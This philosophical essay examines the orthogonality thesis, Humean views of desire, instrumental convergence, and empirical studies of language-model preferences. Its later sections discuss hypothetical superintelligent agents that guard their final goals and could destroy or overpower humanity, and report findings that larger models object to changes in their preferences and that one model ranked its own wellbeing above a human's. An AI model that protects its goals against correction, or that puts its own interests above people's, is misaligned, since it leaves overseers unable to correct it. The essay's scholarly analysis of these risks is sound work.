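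A Humean may say that the man's attitude is bizarre and disastrous for him, but not contrary to reason. This is consistent, but it has an unwelcome consequence. If the man's reasons depend only on what he wants now, he has no reason on Monday to spare himself, even though he knows that on Tuesday he will desperately want the pain to stop. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about future reasons or the guise of caring*, discusses Parfit's related charge that theories basing reasons on desires cannot account for reasons that people will have in the future. A Humean could count the man's future desires as well, which Nagel would welcome. But then the man has a reason that none of his present desires supplies, and the Humean would have to explain why his own future desires count in this way when other people's do not.

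Parfit thought that someone could still base most reasons on desires while accepting that a few desires are irrational in themselves. On this view, a person has most reason to do what would best fulfil her present desires, excluding the irrational ones. This keeps much of the appeal of desire-based theories, but not Hume's claim that no intrinsic desire can be contrary to reason.

In one of his clearest examples, Parfit thought it irrational to care greatly about strangers who live within a mile of one's home and very little about those just beyond, because the boundary is arbitrary. None of his clearest examples involves wickedness. He allowed that a man who cares about nobody else may be deplorable without being irrational, and he left open whether rationality requires us to care about morality or about other people's needs. So even if his argument about Tuesdays succeeds, it does not show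 that Anna's indifference to her promise is irrational. He described irrational desires as desires for something worth avoiding. The desire to see a dog suffer fits that description better, but only if the dog's pain is worth avoiding even for someone who does not care about the dog.

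## Whether an intelligent artificial agent could have any goal

Parfit's man, who doesn't care about pain on a future Tuesday, may be irrational, but he is intelligent enough to predict how much each operation will hurt and book the one he prefers. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) used him to explain the "orthogonality thesis" about artificial agents. The thesis is that almost any degree of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, so it corresponds to an intrinsic desire. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where nearly every point stands for a possible agent. One agent might plan brilliantly and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and another might want only to make as many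 paperclips as possible.

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. He chose this meaning because he wanted to know what artificial agents would do, and a system can be powerful without being rational in any richer sense. So he didn't have to decide whether Parfit was right. An artificial agent that wanted dogs to suffer might be making the mistake that Gregory or Oddie would find in the cruel man, and still be very good at achieving what it wanted.

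This definition doesn't make the thesis true by itself, because it might be impossible to become good at planning without having certain goals. Leonard Dung says in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that an opponent of the thesis has to show that this is impossible.

Bostrom admitted some exceptions. A very simple system could not store a very complicated goal, and an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, adds the case of an agent that needs twenty years each time it checks its goal. He therefore defends a narrower thesis, which still allows for the paperclip maximiser: highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is not too complex to use and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

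### Possible, easy and likely

People who discuss the thesis sometimes go from claiming that such agents are possible to claiming that they are no harder to build than agents with good goals, or that we are likely to build them. The first claim does not imply the others. A novel without the letter "e" is possible, for example, but it is harder to write than an ordinary novel, and few people write one.

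Bostrom's thesis is only about what is possible. He said it does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent a goal of one's choice. He also thought it would be easier to build an agent that counts sand than one with human values, but this is a separate claim about engineering. Armstrong points out that the first artificial intelligences will come from particular teams, whose aims will probably cover only a small part of the range of possible goals. He thinks the thesis is useful to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence alone won't guarantee good goals.

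### What Bostrom takes from Hume

Bostrom compared his thesis with the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that no belief can motivate without a desire. If this theory is true, he said, it defeats the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire certain beliefs, such as that cruelty is wrong, and that these beliefs would necessarily give it certain motives.

Only a strong version of the Humean theory answers the objection. An opponent of Bostrom can agree with Nagel that anyone who acts has a desire, and still say that believing cruelty is wrong would produce a desire. To rule this out, Bostrom would need Sinhababu's claim that reasoning can produce a new desire only from an existing one.

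But the orthogonality thesis can still be true even if that claim is false. If beliefs produce desires only in agents with a suitable disposition, like the one Hobbes had for geometry, an intelligent agent could lack that disposition.

Bostrom used the Humean theory to support his thesis, but he also gave three ways in which the thesis could be true even if that theory is false. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs moved it to do. It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Or it might work so differently from us that it had nothing like our beliefs and desires, but still steered the world towards some outcome. The first possibility is the easiest to accept, because people often act against moral beliefs that do move them.

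### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong sets aside the debate about whether there are moral truths and asks what kinds of agent could exist. He begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. If someone can measure progress towards a goal, they can use that measure as the reward signal, and AIXI will pursue the goal as well as any agent could. No computer could run AIXI, but Armstrong imagines asking such an agent to design a more modest machine that could exist in our world and would achieve the same goal. If the design would work, then the modest machine is possible, even though no one could build AIXI to design it.

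Armstrong then argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe there is some goal that no efficient machine could pursue, even if a whole society spent a million years trying to build one. They must also believe that the society could not pursue the goal itself, however strongly motivated it was. Armstrong thinks this contradicts everything we know about people, who will do almost anything if threatened with death.

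However, a man with a gun to his head does what he is told as a means of staying alive. Armstrong answers that we could make the gunman and the threatened man two parts of a single program. He informally counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, and the combined program would pass this test. So would Quinn's radio man, though many philosophers doubt that he really wants to turn on radios. Armstrong's argument therefore shows more about what intelligent machines could do than about what they could want for its own sake. That is enough for people worried about the paperclips, though a philosopher of desire might expect a claim about "goals" to show more.

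For agents that people could build, Armstrong relies on the variety of human motives. Saints, serial killers and conceptual artists all have human-level intelligence, so he thinks that if we can build human-level machines at all, we can probably build them with any of those people's goals. To extend this to machines much more intelligent than we are, he uses an "Oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions:

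1. Suppose people could build an Oracle.
2. They could also build a human-level agent with some goal G.
3. The agent could ask the Oracle what each possible action would lead to, and choose the one that best achieves G.
4. Together they would make up a superintelligent agent with goal G.

A critic could say that an Oracle wise enough to give the answers would also be good enough to withhold them from an agent that wants to kill everyone. Armstrong's argument does not rule this out. But the critic then has to explain why nobody could build something that gives excellent predictions regardless of how people will use them. Armstrong mentions an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry.

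Armstrong also argues against the idea that all superintelligent machines would end up with the same few goals. If that were true, designers who suspected it and tried to prevent it would fail every time, whatever they tried. He concedes that his arguments do not prove the orthogonality thesis for machines we could build, though he thinks they make it much more likely.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

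In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to an argument that depends on Bostrom's thesis. They state it as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon claim that "intelligence" has a different meaning in each premise. Premise 1 is about general intelligence, which covers everything people can think about, while Premise 2 is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and ethics is one of these domains. They think that an agent better at ethics than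 we are would realise that it should not kill everyone to make paperclips, and would change its goal.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Olle Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. An agent can be beyond our control simply because it is far better than we are at getting what it wants. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to say that a machine built to win at Go could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, but not that killing all humans has "negative utility". Häggström answers that the machine can consider both thoughts. If "negative utility" means winning fewer games, the thought about killing is false. If it means reducing the balance of pleasure over suffering, the machine can see that the thought is true and still care only about Go.

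This seems right, and it removes the ambiguity. But Müller and Cannon could still ask why the machine would never reconsider its goal. Häggström agrees that it could. But to judge whether protecting ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips, it needs a standard, and its only standard is how many paperclips result. Normally it will get more paperclips by keeping its present goal. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a more powerful machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find but offers a permanent heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips in exchange for a change of goal. The paperclip maximiser would accept that offer.

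This resembles Williams's argument about Owen Wingrave, and Müller and Cannon could borrow Korsgaard's answer, that a rational being might also respond to principles that do not depend on its motives. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors made a similar suggestion, Häggström replied that a machine that switched to a worthier goal would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He later admitted that this reply is partly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal of that kind. Still, Häggström has less to prove than Williams, who had to show that nobody could deliberate as Korsgaard describes. A defender of orthogonality needs only one possible agent that does not deliberate that way.

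Dung considers the objection that people often revise their final goals. He suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we do not revise. This is not very convincing, since hunger strikers refuse food for a cause and people give up careers they once valued for their own sake. He also suggests, more convincingly, that something separate from a machine's reasoning may determine its goals, even if this is not true of us.

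In an online discussion, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, one contributor goes further and denies that ethical reasoning can create entirely new desires even in people. On this view, we weigh our desires against each other, and all of them come ultimately from instincts, many of them social. If so, a machine without those instincts would have nothing to weigh against its desire for paperclips. But Häggström's argument doesn't require such a strong claim about people.

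### An agent that knew the moral truth

On a rationalist view like Price's, a superintelligent agent would discover what is right and be moved to act on it. Dung and Häggström both separate the steps this requires:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A superintelligent agent would learn them.
3. Learning them would move the agent to act on them.

Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Each step has serious defenders. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of philosophers who specialise in metaethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that moral judgments necessarily motivate. But Dung notes that people who believe in moral truths are more likely than others to reject internalism, so fairly few may accept both.

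Bostrom would question step 2. He thought an agent could be excellent at planning but lack some faculty needed to grasp moral truths fully. People often act on their moral beliefs, but such an agent could still predict what they will do, because it would only need to know what they believe. A historian, for example, can predict how a medieval knight would respond to an insult without sharing his sense of honour.

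Dung concentrates on step 3. Many internalists hold only that moral judgments motivate people who are practically rational or psychologically normal, and a machine might be neither. The motivation may also be too weak to prevail. Dung then grants, for the sake of argument, that sincere moral judgments always motivate. Suppose a machine says that killing is wrong, can explain why as well as any professor, and turns everyone into paperclips. Internalism allows for such a machine but implies that it was not sincerely judging that killing is wrong, a conclusion Dung calls "not comforting". An internalist would likewise say that Anna does not really believe she ought to water the tomatoes.

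His reply works well if internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgment. It is less effective against McDowell, who would say that the machine has failed to understand something about its victims. If a superintelligence must understand everything, on McDowell's view it would have to be moved. *The domain of orthogonality* similarly argues against Bostrom that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large part of his graph. But they would rule out only agents that grasp those truths, and perhaps only those whose other desires are weaker than the motivation the truths provide. A machine that understood everything except why people's suffering matters could be just as dangerous as a superintelligence, even if it didn't count as one.

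Peter Railton has a different reason to expect intelligent machines to be moral. Dung quotes his suggestion that learning to respond appropriately to evidence and learning to respond appropriately to ethically relevant features of a situation may depend on each other. Part of Railton's evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. If he is right, a machine that learned to solve problems in general would usually learn to be moral too.

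Dung answers that moral understanding does not guarantee moral motivation. This is true, but Railton's hypothesis is about responding to ethically relevant features, which sounds like more than understanding them. Dung's better answer draws on current reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that its designers specify. The same methods can make a system good at earning many different rewards, including pointless ones. Dung leaves open whether this would still hold for systems that can do a wide range of complex tasks in the real world, which are the systems Railton's hypothesis is about.

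There are also possibilities between machines being able to have any goal and all of them ending up with the same one. Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea that machines which revise their goals might settle on one of several stable goals, depending on where they started. Even a machine that settled on the objectively right goal might destroy us. In an example Häggström takes from Bostrom, the moral truth is that we should maximise pleasure, and the machine might then turn all matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produces pleasure most efficiently.

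### Whether an agent must keep its goal

Häggström and Dung both expect a machine to keep its final goal because changing it would make the original goal harder to achieve. Bostrom's "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that agents with very different final goals would share some aims, and he included keeping one's final goal among them. He also listed exceptions. For example, an agent might change its goal so that others would trust it, or because it wanted to be moved by compassion.

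In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goal. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's thesis appeals only to means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has the abandoned goal.

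In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one critic simplifies one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She knows this but does not press it. On the first day she paints as planned. On the second day she no longer wants the wall to be blue, so she stops. According to the argument, she is not instrumentally irrational at any time.

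The critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she keeps wanting it. The authors had anticipated this objection. They agree that people should not normally deprive themselves of means they will need later, but they make an exception when the means they give up is the goal itself. Marian fails to finish the wall only after she has stopped caring about it, so she never fails at a goal she has at the time. The critic answers that irrationality is failing to take the necessary means to a goal, which Marian does while she still has the goal.

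The critic seems to be right about Marian. The paper's reason for the exception would also excuse a man who wants people to remember him after his death and does nothing about it. He will no longer have the goal by the time they could forget him, but he neglects the means to it while he is alive. The paper is more convincing about someone who wakes up and simply finds that she no longer cares about the wall, because she has not broken any rule about means and ends.

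Another contributor to the discussion distinguishes two ways in which a machine might evaluate its future. Let V be the value it gives to the state of the world, s, at each future time t. It could add up either of these:

- V<sub>now</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>), the value of each future state by its present goal
- V<sub>t</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>), the value of each future state by whatever goal it will have then

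*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes the usual argument that a machine fixated on maximising a utility function, or scoring rule, would never knowingly alter it. That argument assumes the machine scores the future by its present rule. Suppose a machine gives one point to each paperclip and will make ten tomorrow. Tonight it could rewrite its rule to give a thousand points to a sunrise, after which it would make no paperclips. If it scores tomorrow by its present rule, it keeps that rule, because rewriting would earn nothing instead of ten points. If it uses whichever rule it will have tomorrow, it rewrites, because the sunrise would then earn a thousand.

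Southan replied on the forum that the paper is not about particular utility functions and does not predict that machines will change their goals. He agreed that preserving a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and found it plausible that we might build machines that protect their goals for other reasons. So even if his argument succeeds, it does not refute the orthogonality thesis. It weakens one reason to expect a machine to keep a bad goal, but gives no reason to expect the machine to adopt a good one.

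Other critics also dispute what people infer from orthogonality, not orthogonality itself. Nathaniel Sharadin supposes that intelligent agents could have any goals, but argues that Bostrom's thesis about shared instrumental aims still needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. He thinks the two accounts he examines undermine the thesis. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the fear of machines seizing power depends on a strong version of instrumental convergence that nobody has yet established.

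### Which Humean claims the thesis needs

The claim that intelligent agents with almost any goal are possible does not depend on any of the three Humean claims. It is compatible with Clarke's view that reason discovers right and wrong, because an agent might not use its reason to discover them or might not care about the result, and with Parfit's view that some intrinsic desires are irrational, because Bostrom's definition of intelligence does not exclude irrational goals. The claim could be true even if some beliefs motivate without a desire, as long as an intelligent agent could lack those beliefs or want something else more. The strong Humean theory of motivation would still make the claim easier to defend.

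How hard it is to build an agent with a particular goal depends on how people build it, so Hume's claims could not show that agents with bad goals are at least as easy to build as agents with good ones. Bostrom himself guessed that the difficulty varies a great deal from goal to goal.

Whether such agents are likely also depends mostly on how people design and train them. The strong theory of motivation is relevant here because it would rule out one route to good goals, in which a machine reasons from moral beliefs alone to a desire to act on them. It would not rule out Railton's route. Hume thought that people care about others because of sympathy, not argument, and he could have accepted that a machine might acquire something like sympathy while learning to get around in the world.

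## Judging the goals of existing AI systems

Bostrom could stipulate what his paperclip maximiser wants, but with a system that already exists, we first have to ask whether it wants anything. Most of this debate is about large language models. These programs learn to produce text from huge quantities of existing text, and companies then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

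### Whether a language agent wants anything

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some existing systems have beliefs and desires. Their main examples are language agents, which combine a language model with a program that stores observations, goals and plans. In Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, each agent starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. The program records the agent's observations as English sentences, uses the language model to pick out the important ones, and gives these back to the model to plan the next day. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plans.

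Several theories of mind imply that this agent wanted a party. On Robert Stalnaker's theory, to want a party is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring one about if one's beliefs were true. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett held, roughly, that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent that has them makes good sense of its behaviour. The agent's conversations would be hard to explain without the goal of a party. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires must be inner states that have meaning, cause behaviour, and work much as common sense says they do. The agent's goal is an English sentence in a file, and the sentence affects what the agent does.

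The main objection is that wanting something requires feeling. On the hedonic theory of desire, someone who wants a party is disposed to feel pleasure when it seems there will be one, so an agent that feels nothing has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we can conceive of a person who acts from duty without any pleasure. They add that if aliens visited, we could know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while still being unsure whether they were conscious.

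The reply is more convincing about belief than about desire. Like Quinn's radio man, the party planner may be disposed to act without ever being pleased or disappointed. Unlike him, it works out what to do for the sake of a goal, but this shows only that it treats the invitations as a means to the party, and leaves open whether it wants the party itself. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also accept that language agents may lack desires if a desire is whatever plays the right part in an empirical theory of the human mind. On one such theory, desires depend on the brain's reward system, and nothing in Smallville seems to function as dopamine does.

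We can ask whether an artificial agent's goals are good without knowing whether it has desires, as long as "goal" means only what its behaviour reliably brings about. But we would need to know that it has desires before we could call one of them mistaken in the sense that Gregory or Oddie would call the cruel man's desire mistaken.

### Evidence of belief

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether it is useful to say that language models have beliefs. They used 500 cases from each of three fields. In the first, the model judged from a patient's profile whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players have secret roles, and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher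 average result.

For each case, they asked the model sixteen separate questions. Three asked how likely something was, and thirteen asked for a decision. Some of the decision questions set a threshold, such as screening the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20 per cent. Others offered a bet that would gain four points if the patient had the disease and lose one point if not. This bet also breaks even at 20 per cent, where 4p = 1 − p and p is the probability of disease. A third group specified how many times worse it would be to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one.

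Smolin and Wilder then looked for a single number between 0 and 1 for each case that would account for all sixteen answers, and interpreted it as the model's degree of belief. To test it, they estimated the number from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Using two numbers for each case made no detectable improvement. For the best models, asking for a probability gave more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Weaker models were less predictable, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described differently.

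These beliefs depend partly on the particular conversation. In a further test of two models, Smolin and Wilder had each model reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Anyone judging a model's goals may likewise have to say whether they mean its goals in general or its goals in one conversation.

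The result about belief does not show whether the models have desires, because the prompts supplied most of what a desire would have. Twelve of the thirteen decisions came with a threshold, payoffs or costs. A model that thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of disease and accepts the four-point bet is acting on its belief, but the researchers told it what it stood to gain. Davidson or Dennett might say that the model must at least want to follow instructions, since a belief alone would not predict a decision. It may, but the study was not designed to test whether the model wants that or anything else for its own sake. Smolin and Wilder also admit that a sceptic could accept all their predictions and still deny that the models have beliefs.

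Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to measure something closer to desire. They counted behaviour as goal-directed if it was more likely to come from pursuing a randomly chosen reward than from choosing actions at random. In artificial environments with ten possible states, the behaviour their method rated as more goal-directed tended to avoid staying put and to keep more states within reach. When they adapted the method to a language model, Llama-2-7B, they could distinguish between two ways of training the model, but this is still far from identifying the model's goals.

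### The handshake robot

Whether a state works as a belief or a desire can depend on a single setting. For example, a robot might start with a prediction of how a handshake will go and have one parameter that determines how far it revises the prediction when the other person does something else. Say it predicts that the two hands will rise ten centimetres, but the person stops at four. With the parameter at 0, the robot keeps its prediction and pushes upwards. At 1, it changes its prediction to four and lets its arm go limp. At 0.5, it changes its prediction to seven and pushes for the remaining three centimetres.

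By Michael Smith's test, the robot's prediction works like a desire at 0 and like a belief at 1. In between, the prediction partly changes to match the world, and the robot partly changes the world to match the prediction. Smith said that a state with both directions of fit would be incoherent, but this robot is coherent, even though its prediction is about the same thing throughout. He could answer that the two tendencies still compete, because the more the prediction changes to match the world, the less the robot has left to change in the world.

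The parameter determines whether the robot or the person gives way, but not which of them ought to. If the person has a bad shoulder, a robot set at 0 may injure her. Raising her hand ten centimetres is wrong because it hurts her, and we cannot learn this from the setting.

The direction of fit is harder to find in a language model. When a chatbot refuses to discuss a subject, we could say that it wants to avoid the subject, or that it firmly expects an assistant like itself to avoid it. We might try to tell these apart by showing the chatbot many conversations in which assistants discuss the subject freely, which should weaken an expectation but not necessarily a desire. But if the chatbot were trained on those conversations, they might change either one, so the test would be inconclusive.

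### Fixed rewards and estimated wants

In reinforcement learning, designers usually specify a program's goal separately from how it represents the world. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) describe this standard approach using chess in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*. The designer chooses in advance how the program represents the board, including where the pieces are and whose turn it is. The designer also chooses a reward function, which might give 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. As the program plays, it learns which positions tend to lead to wins, so the value it gives to a position responds to evidence, but nothing it learns about chess could show that a win should be worth less than 1.

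Amir and colleagues doubt that living creatures separate facts from goals so sharply. Someone who only wants to walk to the park can treat every route as the same, but if she also wants coffee, she has to distinguish the routes that pass her favourite café. Her goal therefore affects how she represents the world. This is plausible, but her goal determines only which facts she needs to keep track of. Which routes pass the café doesn't depend on whether she wants coffee.

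In an assistance game, the designer does not fix the whole objective in advance. The agent's aim is to give a particular person what she wants, but it starts out unsure what that is and treats her behaviour as evidence. Suppose it thinks she is as likely to want tea as coffee. It brings her coffee, and she pours it away. The agent assumes that she would do this with probability 0.8 if she wanted tea and 0.2 if she wanted coffee. Its new credence that she wants tea is:

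(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

If the agent scores one point for bringing the drink she wants, making tea is now worth 0.8 points on average and making coffee 0.2. Before she poured the coffee away, each was worth 0.5. If she had kept the coffee, the agent's credence that she wants tea would have fallen to 0.2.

Evidence can change the agent's estimate of what she wants, but not its aim of serving her. Her pouring away the coffee is evidence about which drink will score a point, not about whether points should depend on what she wants. Even if she told the agent to serve her brother from now on, it would obey because that was what she wanted. The agent's preference for making tea resembles Hume's example of longing for a fruit that someone thinks is delicious, because it is instrumental and depends on a belief, whereas the aim of serving her does not depend on such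 a belief.

This design helps when the designer doesn't know exactly what a person wants, but not when the person wants something bad. An agent serving the man who wants his neighbour's dog to suffer would learn this from his behaviour and help him. The designer might instead tell the agent to estimate what is good, so that its aims would respond to evidence of value, as some of Hume's critics think human desires do. But the designer would have to decide what counts as such evidence, and could easily get it wrong. Even the figures of 0.8 and 0.2 would be misleading if the woman poured away her coffee because it was cold.

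### Asking language models what they prefer

To try to learn what language models want for its own sake, researchers ask them to choose between outcomes and look for a pattern in the choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders.

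They then gave each outcome an average value, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures how much its value fluctuates. Their formula for the probability that a model chooses x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) ÷ √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

Φ converts the result into a probability. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The better this formula fits a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

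The formula fitted larger models' choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60 per cent of the time. Some alarming values emerged, with GPT-4o's choices implying that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also objected more to future changes in their strongest preferences, as Bostrom might have expected, though Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

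Later studies dispute how coherent and stable these preferences are. For *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the outcomes and wrote a series of seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They asked models to choose between each version and each of the same 30 other statements, repeating every pairing 20 times. If a model's preferences are coherent, improving an outcome should never make the model choose it less often. Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5 per cent of the series passed this test. Yet when models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one about 97 per cent of the time.

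A model that prefers a better room to a worse one, the worse room to a beach hut, and the hut to the better room has circular preferences, like those of someone open to a money pump. But the test is strict, since one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. The models did respond to the improvements, and Ajayi and colleagues could predict most of the choices they had held back from their analysis. Their results count more clearly against the claim that coherence grows with size. Without extra reasoning, the medium-sized GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1 per cent of the time and the larger GPT-5.4 passed 41.3 per cent. Letting the models reason first raised these figures to 74.3 and 58.6 per cent.

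Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that a model may switch between several preference orderings, each internally consistent. They asked seven models to compare jokes, choose whom a runaway car should kill, and answer factual questions about city populations and radioactive half-lives. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. A parliament can produce a circle like this even if each member votes consistently.

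To rule out mere noise, Chawla and colleagues used a stricter standard. If a model chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. Nearly every combination of model and task broke this rule more than a single noisy ordering would allow, and a mixture of orderings often predicted the choices better. But the rule assumes that all items are equally noisy. Mazeika and colleagues let the variance differ between outcomes, so their formula can break the rule even when there are no circular preferences. Circular preferences like GPT-OSS's are therefore better evidence against their account. The models also broke the rule when comparing city populations, so breaking it need not come from conflicting values.

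*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether each of six models gave numerical answers that could all come from a single scale of value in dollars, and rejected this for all six. Some answers conflicted enough to reverse which offer the model preferred. The study used hand-written examples. It also assumed that an extra dollar is worth the same however much money one already has, so a model could fail the test and still have consistent preferences of another kind.

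Preferences also depend on what the model is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models. They asked each question both on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which had better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. Choices differed significantly in 37 per cent of the comparisons between tasks. In another experiment, with 50 outcomes, the broad ranking stayed much the same, but rates of exchange, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5.

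A person might also write one thing in a newspaper and another on Reddit without changing her mind. So Trhlik and colleagues may have found a change in what the models wrote for a task rather than in what they want, if they want anything. But the same doubt applies to Mazeika and colleagues' results, which come from models' stated choices. Together, the studies support the claim that models' choices have some stable structure, but not that each model has one fixed set of values.

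### Five checks on one bad goal

Greater coherence would not make a model's values better. Suppose a company builds an agent to run a dog shelter, and something in its training leaves it with the goal of making the dogs suffer, for no further purpose. It understands dogs well, chooses effective means, and always prefers more suffering to less. According to the orthogonality thesis, such an agent could also be highly intelligent. There are at least five ways to check it for faults:

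| Check | Would it catch this goal? | Is it a standard of rationality? |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | No | Only if the belief goes against the agent's evidence |
| Wrong means | No | Yes, if the agent fails to take means it believes necessary |
| Inconsistent preferences | No | Yes |
| Worthless end | Yes, if the dogs' pain is bad whatever the agent wants | Disputed |
| Departure from the developer's specification | Yes, if the specification says to look after the dogs | No |

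Checking for false beliefs would catch an agent that kept the kennels freezing because it thought dogs liked the cold, but not the agent in the example, which turns off the heating because it knows they don't. Even a false belief isn't necessarily irrational, as the example of Lois and her contaminated fish showed.

Checking the means would catch an agent that knew its plan required the heating to be off but left it on. The agent would be incoherent, like a burglar who knows he needs a ladder but doesn't fetch it. Correcting this fault would make things worse for the dogs, because the agent would then turn the heating off.

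The agent would do very well on consistency tests. If Ajayi and colleagues wrote seven outcomes in which the dogs suffered more and more, the agent would choose each one more often than the one before. Mazeika and colleagues' formula would fit its choices closely. These tests could reveal what the agent prefers, as they revealed GPT-4o's exchange rates, but someone would still have to see that those preferences were terrible.

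We can see what is wrong with the goal by asking whether it is worth pursuing. Parfit and Hume would disagree about whether such a goal is also irrational, but the company doesn't need to settle this before it switches the agent off. It needs some view about what is bad for dogs, which it can't get by measuring how well the agent's preferences fit together.

Comparing the goal with the company's specification is easier, provided the specification is clear. If it requires only that the kennels be quiet, an agent that terrifies the dogs into silence might comply. If the cruel man wrote it, an agent would meet it by hurting the dogs and violate it by protecting them. So a departure from the specification is not always a fault in the product, and it is a fault in the agent's rationality only if the agent intends to follow the specification and knows that hurting the dogs would break it. The agent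 in the example has no such intention, so its attitudes do not clash, just as Anna's need not clash when she leaves the tomatoes to die.
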